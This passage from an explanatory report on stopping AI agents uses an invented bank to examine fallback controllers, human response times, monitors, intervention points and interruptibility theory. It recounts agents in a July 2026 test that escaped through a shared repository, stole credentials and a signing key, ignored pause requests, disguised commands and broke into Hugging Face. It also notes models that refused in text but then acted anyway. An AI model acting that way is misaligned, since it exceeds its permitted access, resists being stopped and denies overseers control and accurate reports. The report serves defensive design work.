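3. At each check, a small decision program calculates every state that the system could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller commands.
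4. If all of those states are recoverable, the complex controller stays in charge. If even one is not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

Safety then depends on the simple controller, the decision program, the sensors and the engineers' model of the system all being right, but not on the complex controller.

The invented bank's liquidity agent suits this design because it works with numbers that have known limits. Suppose the payment account must never fall below £100 million. The fallback program needs ten minutes to bring in funds from a reserve, during which £10 million of payments will leave the account, so the recoverable region begins at £110 million. If the decision program checks once a minute, and the agents together can lower the balance by at most £5 million between checks, the decision program must switch to the fallback at £115 million.

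Most of what language-model agents do is harder to describe this way. No equation predicts the consequences of an email, and once an agent has sent one there may be no recoverable state to return to, so the check has to come before the action. In many cases the decision program could be a set of fixed limits on the amounts and recipients in the agent's requests and on the tools it may combine. The simple controller would be conventional software or a queue for staff, with a narrower service. The limits should cover inputs as well as outputs. When the sanctions list was incomplete, every balance in the bank looked normal, and only a rule about the list itself, such as a minimum length, would have triggered the switch.

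The limits also have to be enforced by a program outside the agent that blocks its requests, because an agent can say it will stop and then continue. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which several models refused a malicious request in text but later began to inspect or change the system anyway. The paper attributes this to the lack of any mechanism that treated a refusal as final, which left the models' later planning unconstrained.

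### When attackers target the safety layer

In 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the process. Investigators found malware, now called Triton, that could reprogram the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. The attackers had reached the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. Each controller has a physical key switch that can block changes to its program, but the switches were set to allow changes.

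The controllers ran the same program on redundant processors and compared the results. When the results didn't match, they shut the process down, which exposed the attack. The security company FireEye, which disclosed the malware that December, judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

A disabled safety system is hard to notice because a working one also takes no action on most days. The Saudi plant was lucky that the attackers made a mistake and that its safety controllers shut it down when they failed. In a system that must keep running, a shutdown could itself cause harm.

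Designers of agent networks should likewise protect the limits at least as well as the agents. No agent should have permission to change its own limits, the program that enforces them or the log that records violations. A change should require a second person, and preferably a physical action like turning the key. The limits need protection from the agents themselves as well as from outside attackers. Perez recounts that the OpenAI agents that escaped their test in July 2026 set about evading the automated program that graded them.

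### Time available and time required

This equipment doesn't help if the plan relies on a person who has too little time to act. Nuclear regulators have written the most explicit rules on this. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives criteria for when a power plant can rely on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire.

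The report defines the *time available* as the period from the cue for an action to the harm that will follow if nobody takes it. The time required has two parts. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching equipment and instructions, traveling to the right place, performing the action and checking that it worked. The difference between the time available and the time required is the margin:

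margin = time available − (diagnosis time + implementation time)

The margin must be positive consistently, not just once. The NRC calls an action *feasible* if people can perform it in time, and gives the example of a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three. The action is *reliable* only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat different conditions. By these definitions, a single successful demonstration shows that a takeover point is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

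In the invented bank, about 100 payments wait in the release queue, so the first improper payment leaves five minutes after the faulty list loads. Suppose an alert sounds as the list loads, and staff need one minute to notice it, four to diagnose the problem, one to hold the queue and one to confirm that payments have stopped. That adds up to seven minutes, so the takeover finishes two minutes too late. If nobody notices the problem until 10:12, as in the original example, improper payments have already been leaving for seven minutes.

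The bank could give staff a better chance of acting in time in two ways. It could hold every payment for 14 minutes, twice the seven that staff need, but this would keep £14 million waiting in the queue. It could also remove the need for staff to diagnose the problem. The NRC distinguishes reactive actions, which require operators to work out what has changed, from preventive actions, which they take as soon as they detect and locate a fire. A standing instruction to hold the queue whenever the list is much shorter than the previous day's would be preventive, and would cut the time staff need to about three minutes.

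### How much credit a person earns

How large the margin should be depends on how much people vary. The NRC convened a panel of experts in 2004 to consider this for fires, and analysts of nuclear fires often look for a margin of 100%, meaning twice the time required. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that turns the question into a probability. In its usual form, the chance that a crew has not responded by the end of a time window is

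*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*m*)/σ)

where *T* is the window, *m* is the median response time, σ measures how widely crews vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For illustration, take a median of three minutes and a σ of 0.7. A six-minute window leaves a 16% chance of no response, and a 12-minute window about 2%. Doubling the median is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because half of all crews are slower than the median and some are much slower.

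The best-known figures come from THERP, a handbook on human error that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. On its standard curve, a control room team has practically no chance of diagnosing an abnormal event within one minute. The probability of failure falls to about 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. A bank should not adopt these numbers, because they rest largely on expert judgment and are for trained crews with good alarms and procedures. They do show that nuclear analysts rely very little on operators' diagnosis in the first few minutes.

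Process plants are even more cautious. In layer of protection analysis, a common method for judging whether a plant has enough safeguards, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. They usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. If a vessel would overheat once in ten years, an alarm with a trained operator reduces this to about once in a hundred years, while a good automatic safety function can reduce the frequency by a factor of 100 or more. Engineers count the operator's contribution only if there is a clear alarm, a written response and enough time, often at least ten minutes. The alarm must also be independent of whatever has failed, so an orchestrator's alert about its own malfunction would not count.

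Regulators have also been reluctant to let a person be the only safeguard. The NRC (2005) proposed a rule that would have accepted manual actions during certain fires only where the area also had fire detectors and automatic suppression, but later withdrew it. A separate NRC document notes that manual actions are typically less reliable than passive protection such as fire barriers. It also records the complaint that many of the criteria in NUREG-1852 are theoretical and hard to apply.

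### A warning of 37 seconds

AI agents can leave an operator much less time to act than a nuclear plant does. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that predicts when an agent is about to break a safety rule. They focused on violations that build up over several steps, such as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary outside the company. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they leak data.

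After each step, the monitor updates a record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to every other in a single step. Repeatedly multiplying the table of these probabilities by itself gives the chance of a violation within any given number of steps. For a run at the mild level, the chance was 13% at the next step and 46% within five steps.

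The chance of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the type of task. It was 85% for an agent at the mild level in research and communication tasks, but below 5% at every level in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a different table for each type of task. In 72 further runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones.

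These results probably overstate the monitor's performance. All the runs took place in a simulated environment, with tasks that offered opportunities to go wrong. The labels came from a classifier that could not read the content of an email, so an agent that had properly removed the confidential details could still count as a violator. The classifier labeled all 100 communication runs as violations. The monitor classifies steps in much the same way, so it was partly predicting the output of rules like its own.

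Even at face value, the average warning of 3.7 steps is short. If each step takes ten seconds, which is an assumption and not a result of the study, the warning lasts 37 seconds. With the three-minute median response time and the spread assumed earlier, about 99% of crews would not have responded by then. Most warnings came two to seven steps ahead, or 20 to 70 seconds under the same assumption, and a plan that relies on the average will fail whenever the warning is shorter.

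A machine therefore has to pause the agent before a person decides what to do next. The monitor needs less than a thousandth of a millisecond per step, so it can block a request before it runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested language models as judges, which took about 0.6 seconds per step. That would be fast enough here, but the better of the two judges caught only 58% of violations and wrongly flagged 47% of safe runs. Once the agent is paused, the person no longer has to keep up with it and can take as long as the service can tolerate the pause, which depends on the fallback.

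### When is a stop worth its cost?

An automatic stop needs a threshold, and simple arithmetic supplies a starting point. Let *C* be the cost of a stop, *L* the loss that it would avert and *p* the probability that the loss will otherwise occur. Carrying on costs *pL* on average and stopping costs *C*, so stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a stop costs £50,000 and would avert a loss of £2 million, the threshold is a 2.5% chance that something is wrong. Staff who wait until they are fairly sure will wait far too long. *L* includes only the loss that a stop can still prevent, so if half the money has already gone, *L* falls to £1 million and the threshold rises to 5%.

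A monitor can raise an alert even when the probability is below the threshold. More than half of the runs in the SafetyDrift study ended in a violation, whereas a bank would hope for very few. Suppose one task in 1,000 ends in a violation and the monitor performs as it did in the study. In 10,000 tasks, it would catch nine or ten real violations and raise nearly 1,200 false alarms. Each alert would have about a 0.8% chance of being real, which is too low to justify a £50,000 stop.

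It would easily justify a smaller one, such as pausing a single task. If that pause costs £500, the threshold for averting the same loss is 0.025%. This supports the graduated response that Bengio and colleagues recommend, in which weak evidence triggers a cheap pause and strong evidence triggers an expensive stop. It doesn't solve the staffing problem, because people would still have to review about 125 alerts to find one real violation, which risks approval fatigue.

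The formula also assumes that the bank can put a price on the harm and cares only about the average result. A hospital can't easily put a price on harm, and a loss large enough to ruin the bank would justify stopping at a lower probability than the formula gives. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the threshold as a policy decision for the same reason, and suggest a more cautious setting for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

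### What governments ask of plants that use AI

On December 3, 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers AI agents as well as simpler machine learning.

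Its main recommendation, which resembles Simplex, is that every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching away from the AI, such as a minimum level of performance, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their existing safety and emergency procedures. Supplier contracts should state when AI features can be turned off and give the operator control over this.

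The agencies also advise operators to send data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the control network, and to limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. On this view, a language model might help plan maintenance but should not serve as the safety instrumented system.

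To preserve the fallback, the guidance tells operators to maintain their staff's manual skills and to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. It also recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which would help staff trace what the AI did.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves each plant to work out the most difficult numbers. CISA and its partners warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. Yet they rely heavily on human involvement and give no method for checking whether a person has enough time to respond. A plant could follow the guidance by adding an approval screen and a manual mode, and still have an operator who needs seven minutes when the process allows five.

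## Where in an agent network can a stop take effect?

In a plant, a takeover ends with a physical change, such as a closed valve or a stopped motor. An agent network has no single equivalent. In the invented bank, the model may run on a supplier's computers, while the program that carries out its requests runs on the bank's own and payments go through a third system that belongs to neither. Where staff intervene determines what stops, what continues and whose help they need.

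### Seven places to intervene

Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent. He adds that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh, the channel agents use to communicate. In the table, the *deployer* is the organization that uses the agent, in this case the bank.

| Site | What a stop achieves | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no more output | Requests it has already issued | Model provider |
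| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may retry or find another tool or route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program running the agent stops | The model stays available, and the program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
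| The compute hardware | New processors become unavailable | Processors already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment stops | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Utility or data center |
| The channel between agents | The agents can't pass on messages or work | Each agent alone, until it finds another channel | Whoever runs the shared service |

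Stopping a model's output and shutting down its servers have the same effect on a single agent. But a provider can refuse one customer's requests and keep serving everyone else, while shutting down the servers affects every customer who relies on them. If all three of the bank's agents use the same model, losing it stops them all, along with any other software that needs it, which might include the tool staff use to read the agents' logs.

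Neither stop halts the program on the bank's own server. If the model has just requested a batch of 20 payments, the program can still send them. If its developers set up a second supplier as a backup, the program may switch to that supplier's model. Shutting down the program's server avoids both problems, but cloud systems often restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so staff also have to disable the restart.

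Hardware is the least developed place to put a stop. Perez describes proposals for processors that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorization. Without renewal, they would stop, as with a watchdog timer. That might suit a dangerous experiment, but in a hospital a late renewal could halt agents at a moment nobody chose, with no fallback ready.

Perez also points out that no stop at any site undoes what an agent has already sent.

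### One agent, one workflow or the whole network

Staff also have to choose how much to stop. They can stop one agent, such as the screening agent, and leave the others running. They can stop a *workflow*, meaning one line of work at whatever stage it has reached, such as every payment cleared with the faulty sanctions list. Or they can stop the whole network, including the orchestrator.

At 10:12, the bank needed to stop only the workflow. That requires each request to carry a label identifying its job and the list it relied on, so that the payment system or a program in front of it can refuse suspect requests.

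Stopping a single agent is simplest if it has its own *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use a service. In the tests that led to the July incident, OpenAI gave many groups of agents the same credential for a shared service. Revoking it would have cut them all off, and a log of its use could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential and is building tools to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task.

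Revoking an agent's credential is usually more dependable than telling the agent to stop. An agent may ignore an instruction, but once the bank revokes its credential, the payment system rejects its requests whatever the model produces. An agent may also obey an instruction from the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop messages between agents are no more dependable than instructions from people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's complaint that another group "ignored our pause requests".

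Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't recall a payment that the payment system has already accepted. Many services also accept a digital pass until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so a pass that lasts five minutes is much safer than one that lasts a year. In July some of the agents obtained one-year passes. They also stole a signing key, which let them forge new passes. When that happens, staff have to replace the key and look for accounts the agents created, because agents can still make new credentials after staff cancel the known ones.

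### Pausing the payment agents one at a time

Suppose the bank can pause only one of its three agents, and does so for ten minutes.

Pausing only the screening agent stops the whole service after a delay. The release agent empties its queue in five minutes, and then neither it nor the liquidity agent has any work. After ten minutes, 200 unscreened payments are waiting.

Pausing the release agent stops money from leaving, which is the most urgent aim. But the screening agent keeps clearing 20 payments a minute, so the queue grows from 100 to 300 in ten minutes. If the sanctions list is faulty, staff have to recheck those 200 extra payments. The liquidity agent also moves another £10 million into an account from which no payments are going out. When the release agent resumes at its usual 20 a minute, each new payment waits 15 minutes instead of five, and the backlog clears only if the agent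 speeds up or fewer payments arrive.

Pausing the liquidity agent appears to change nothing. The other two agents carry on, and the balance of the payment account falls by £1 million a minute. A balance of £130 million would take 20 minutes to reach £110 million, the level at which the simple fallback program has to take over. By then, staff who had paused the agent as a precaution might have forgotten about it.

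Each pause moves the problem elsewhere. Depending on which agent is paused, unscreened payments pile up, a queue overfills or an account drains. A pause button for a single agent should therefore also trigger a planned response from the others. For example, pausing the release agent could make the liquidity agent stop adding cover and the screening agent treat its results as provisional.

### Halting the network coherently

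To stop all three agents, the bank should first block new actions, starting with those it can't reverse. It should close the release agent's access to the payment system, then close the liquidity agent's access to the accounts, and then pause the screening agent. In the opposite order, payments would keep leaving the bank while staff dealt with the other two agents.

Next, staff have to account for in-flight actions. Suppose the release agent's program has logged 140 requests since the faulty clearances reached it, and the payment system has confirmed 139. Either the unconfirmed request never arrived, or the payment went through and the confirmation got lost. Resending the request might pay the supplier twice, and writing it off might leave the supplier unpaid. Staff should look up the request's reference number in the payment system and treat the payment's status as unknown until they have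 an answer.

They also need a consistent record of the whole network, which is hard to get. Suppose one program keeps account A, with £100 million, another keeps account B, with £50 million, and £10 million moves from A to B. If staff read A before the money leaves and B after it arrives, they count £160 million. If they read B before it arrives and A after it leaves, they count £140 million. Even readings taken at the same instant would miss any money in transit.

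The computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution in 1985, now called the Chandy-Lamport snapshot. It uses a *marker*, a special message that travels along the same connections as ordinary ones, and it has three rules:

1. Any program can begin. It records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections before sending anything else.
2. A program that receives a marker for the first time immediately records its own state and sends out markers in the same way.
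3. After recording its state, a program notes every message that arrives on each incoming connection until a marker arrives on that connection. Those messages were in transit.

Suppose B's program begins by recording £50 million and sending a marker to A. Before the marker arrives, A sends £10 million to B, which leaves A with £90 million. A then receives the marker, records £90 million and sends its own marker, which travels behind the money. B receives the £10 million before A's marker, so it records that sum as in transit. The snapshot contains £90 million at A, £50 million at B and £10 million in transit, a correct total of £150 million.

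The result may not match the state of the network at any single moment, but it never shows a message being received without also showing that it was sent. Staff can therefore use it to work out which later actions relied on which earlier ones.

The original method records a system's state without stopping it. A bank could use it to halt the system by adding a rule that each program starts no new actions after recording its state. Once every program has received a marker on every incoming connection, no messages are still in transit between them. The ordinary programs around the models should handle the markers, since a model might not follow the rules.

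The method works only if connections deliver every message in order and every participant takes part. Other banks will not respond to the markers, so the bank still has to check payments to them by reference number. The invented agents also communicate by changing marks in a shared record, so the database that holds it must take part too. If every request passes through one orchestrator that keeps a complete log, the bank may be able to get the same picture from the log with less effort. Neither approach captures messages on a channel that nobody knows about.

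Staff then have to confirm that the halt worked by checking the payment system's running total instead of the agents' reports. A payment normally leaves every three seconds, so a total that doesn't change for a minute suggests the usual route is closed. A harmless test request with the revoked credential should fail. Staff should also check other accounts and routes, because a program that has lost one tool may have found another.

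Finally, the logs have to survive. Before staff shut down any server, they should copy its logs to storage that the agents can't change.

### What stopped the agents in July 2026

OpenAI's test measured how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards turned off. The agents had no open access to the internet, but many could install software from a shared internal repository. The agents began leaving one another notes there and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13.

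The first chances to stop the test came earlier. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the repository. The next day OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This was a stop at the tool interface. Rebuilding the repository also wiped the message board, although nobody had planned this as a way to stop the agents from communicating. The response leaders did not know how significant the board was.

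The tests resumed on July 7 with the same kinds of agents and tasks. On July 8 agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method. Closing the channel had delayed them by a few days, but they still had a reason to communicate and another way to do it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

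Between July 11 and July 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring found the intrusion. The company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It acted at the system on the receiving end, which the table does not include. An independent limit on transfers protects a payment system in the same way.

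Hugging Face's actions may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the board fell sharply late on July 13.

Whatever ended the attack on Hugging Face did not end the agents' activity at OpenAI. They turned back to the company's network, and another alert went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine that hosted the repository.

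OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Until then, OpenAI could have halted the model but did not know that its agents were the attackers, and Hugging Face could only defend its own machines. A bank's agents should therefore identify themselves in every request, so that a payment network's operators know whom to call when they notice a problem.

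Even then, the halt took days to complete. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the repository that the agents had used for messages. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found one more version still running. Keys and code from the earlier attack also stayed in shared storage after the agents that left them there were gone, and on July 19 agents using a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. A thorough halt therefore has to cover what agents have stored as well as the agents themselves.

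METR found that agents in the incident had also successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. Either way, a log kept by the tool or service that receives a request is safer evidence than the agent's own account.

When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran an open model on its own machines instead. A bank should choose its analysis tools in advance and make sure they don't depend on a model it may have to stop.

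OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging serious behavior. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds. A pause within an hour might have made a large difference at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from one compromised program to administrator access on several groups of machines. In the invented bank, £60 million would leave in an hour. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence about the next incident, because the company refined its methods by studying this one.

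The account of the response comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine it, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. A bank can't use a test with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks to estimate how often its own agents would behave this way, but the test does show how a stop at one site can leave the others open.

### Cutting the power

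*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. This matters because cutting the electricity seems to be the one stop that no software can evade.

The paper sets out six escalating responses: detection, revoking credentials or voluntarily disconnecting the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting grid power. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. It matters only if the developer can't or won't act, the agent has compromised the controls, or people can't agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable agent could cause several of these failures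 at once by deceiving the people in charge.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it in rented data center space. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent. The agent creates unlisted credentials and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Officials would first have to find the machines, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can happen at many small sites. If the companies involved refused to cooperate, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Even then the machines might stay on, since data centers in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

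These obstacles arise even in a fairly favorable case, since the paper covers only agents that can't quickly move elsewhere. If an agent can set itself up on other machines before officials find it and issue an order, cutting the power will probably fail, and Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop".

The legal analysis covers US government powers, so it doesn't apply to a bank that wants to switch off its own equipment, but the bank would still face the physical problem. Banks install batteries and generators to keep their computers running through a power cut, so staff would have to disconnect those too. Cutting the power could also disable the fallback program and the payment screens, and Perez warns that it may corrupt the logs. If a bank wants to keep this option, it should run the agents on separate machines from the fallback program, with a separate power supply.

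If the model runs in a supplier's data center, the bank can't cut its power, but it can block the network connection to the supplier, which is quicker and leaves the bank's own machines running. Any requests the model has already sent will still be waiting in the bank's programs, so staff will need to hold those as well.

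## Will the agents accept being interrupted?

Controls outside an agent can stop it whether or not it cooperates, but a cooperative agent is easier to stop cleanly. A cooperative payment agent, for example, finishes or cancels any transfer it has started and doesn't look for another route to the payment system. An agent might not cooperate if training has taught it to avoid interruptions or if stopping would keep it from reaching a goal. It might also obey someone who has no authority to interrupt it.

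### Learning to avoid the button

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor the actions that bring the most reward over time. If people often interrupt it in a particular situation, it receives less reward there, so it may learn to avoid that situation to keep from being interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analyzed this problem for a single agent in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definitions and extends them to several agents.

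The definitions use four symbols:

- π is the agent's ordinary *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation.
- π<sub>INT</sub> is the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as doing nothing.
- *I* is 1 while someone is pressing the stop button and 0 otherwise.
- θ is the probability, at a given step, that the agent obeys the button.

At each step, an interruptible agent follows the interruption policy π<sub>INT</sub> with probability *I* × θ and its own policy π otherwise. It is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would earn the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent complies when interrupted and doesn't take possible future interruptions into account when choosing its other actions.

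Some learning algorithms have this property and others don't. Q-learning, which does under suitable conditions, keeps a table of values *Q*(*x*, *a*), its estimates of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *x*. After each step it updates the table:

new *Q*(*x*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α × (*r* + γ × max *Q*(*y*, *a*′))

Here *r* is the reward just received, *y* is the new situation, α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. "Max" selects the highest value among the actions *a*′ available in *y*. Q-learning therefore uses the value of the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be the forced one.

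Suppose the invented bank's liquidity agent can move funds in large or small transfers. Large transfers lead to a situation worth 10 if the agent carries on, but staff interrupt half the time, and a forced pause is worth 0. Small transfers lead to a situation worth 7 and are never interrupted. A Q-learning agent values large transfers at 10 and keeps choosing them. A SARSA agent values them at 5 on average and switches to small ones, so it has learned to avoid its supervisors' attention. A variant of SARSA removes this problem by using, in its updates, the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

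The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so it can't obey every stop from the beginning, and θ rises toward 1 only slowly. In one schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient, θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. The schedule allows for the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. θ could rise faster in practice, but this kind of training still belongs in a simulator.

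### How one agent's interruption changes another

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two self-driving cars, Adam's in front and Bob's behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn from a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close. Adam sometimes brakes, which slows both cars, but never when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this prevents the braking. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even in snow. This could happen even if each car used a safely interruptible algorithm, because nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, and its algorithm treats Adam's braking as part of its environment.

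When several agents keep adapting to one another, there may be no single best policy to compare them with. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of each update. The agents must still try everything indefinitely while θ approaches 1, and for every agent

P(next *Q* | current *Q*s, *s*, *a*, θ) = P(next *Q* | current *Q*s, *s*, *a*)

P means probability and the vertical bar means "given". The current *Q*s are all the agents' tables, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. Once these are known, the probability of obeying an interruption must not affect what an agent learns next.

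Q-learning agents meet this condition if they can see what all the others do, but not if they see only their own actions. We can prove this with a simple game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent toward 0 and the second toward 1, which the second already prefers. When the first chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability (ε/2) × (1 − θ), where ε is the chance that the second agent chooses at random and θ is the chance that it is interrupted. If ε is 0.2, that probability is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first agent's estimate of its own action thus depends on how often people interrupt the other agent. Similarly, if staff often paused the release agent, the liquidity agent could learn to set aside too little money for payments and leave the account short on a normal day.

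The fix is to tell every agent, at each step, whether any of them has been interrupted, and to exclude the interrupted steps from learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works if the interruption doesn't depend on the result of the action taken in that step. But staff often press pause because a result looks bad. If the bank discarded the step that prompted the pause as well as the steps during it, the agent would never learn that the action went wrong.

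These theorems cover agents that use finite tables and see the whole situation, which doesn't describe a language model. A model that stays fixed while it works can't learn to avoid interruptions, but its developer may later train it on records of that work. The bank's logs should therefore mark exactly when each interruption began and ended.

### The off-switch game

An agent that has learned nothing from interruptions may still have a reason to prevent one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

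Suppose the liquidity agent believes that a transfer has a 60% chance of gaining the bank £10,000 and a 40% chance of losing it £10,000. Acting at once is worth £2,000 on average. A supervisor with perfect judgment would permit the transfer only if it was good, so waiting is worth £6,000, and the agent does £4,000 better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ:

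Δ = E[*p*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

*E* is the average over the agent's beliefs, and *p*(*U*) is the probability that the person permits an action worth *U*. With a perfect supervisor, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor is right with probability *q*, waiting is worth £10,000 × *q* − £4,000, which beats acting at once only if *q* is above 60%. An agent that is 95% sure will defer only to a supervisor who is right more than 95% of the time, and a completely certain agent only to one who is never wrong. A larger possible loss lowers the accuracy required. If the loss were £100,000, the agent that is 95% sure would defer to a supervisor who is right only 66% of the time.

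For beliefs that follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* is the average rate at which the person's probability of permitting an action rises with its value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to accept an off switch when it is more uncertain and when the person has better judgment. If a supervisor with approval fatigue permits everything, *S* and *C* are both zero and the agent gains nothing by waiting. In the opposite example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

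An agent that doubts everything is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. The model also covers only one decision and assumes that the agent can learn only from the person's response. With other sources of information, the agent might disable the switch, find out more and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. Neither analysis predicts how often a language model will defer, because developers don't give language models an explicit *U* to maximize.

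### Changing what the agent wants

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents the argument that this is hard. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can act to make a press less likely or more likely. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and more likely if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. Most of the assumptions require only consistent preferences and planning. The one most open to dispute is that the agent cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the button.

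Thorstad objects that a request to stop changes the situation. It is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to honor it. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. The objection is sound if the agent interprets the request correctly and gives it enough weight, which a bank would have to test.

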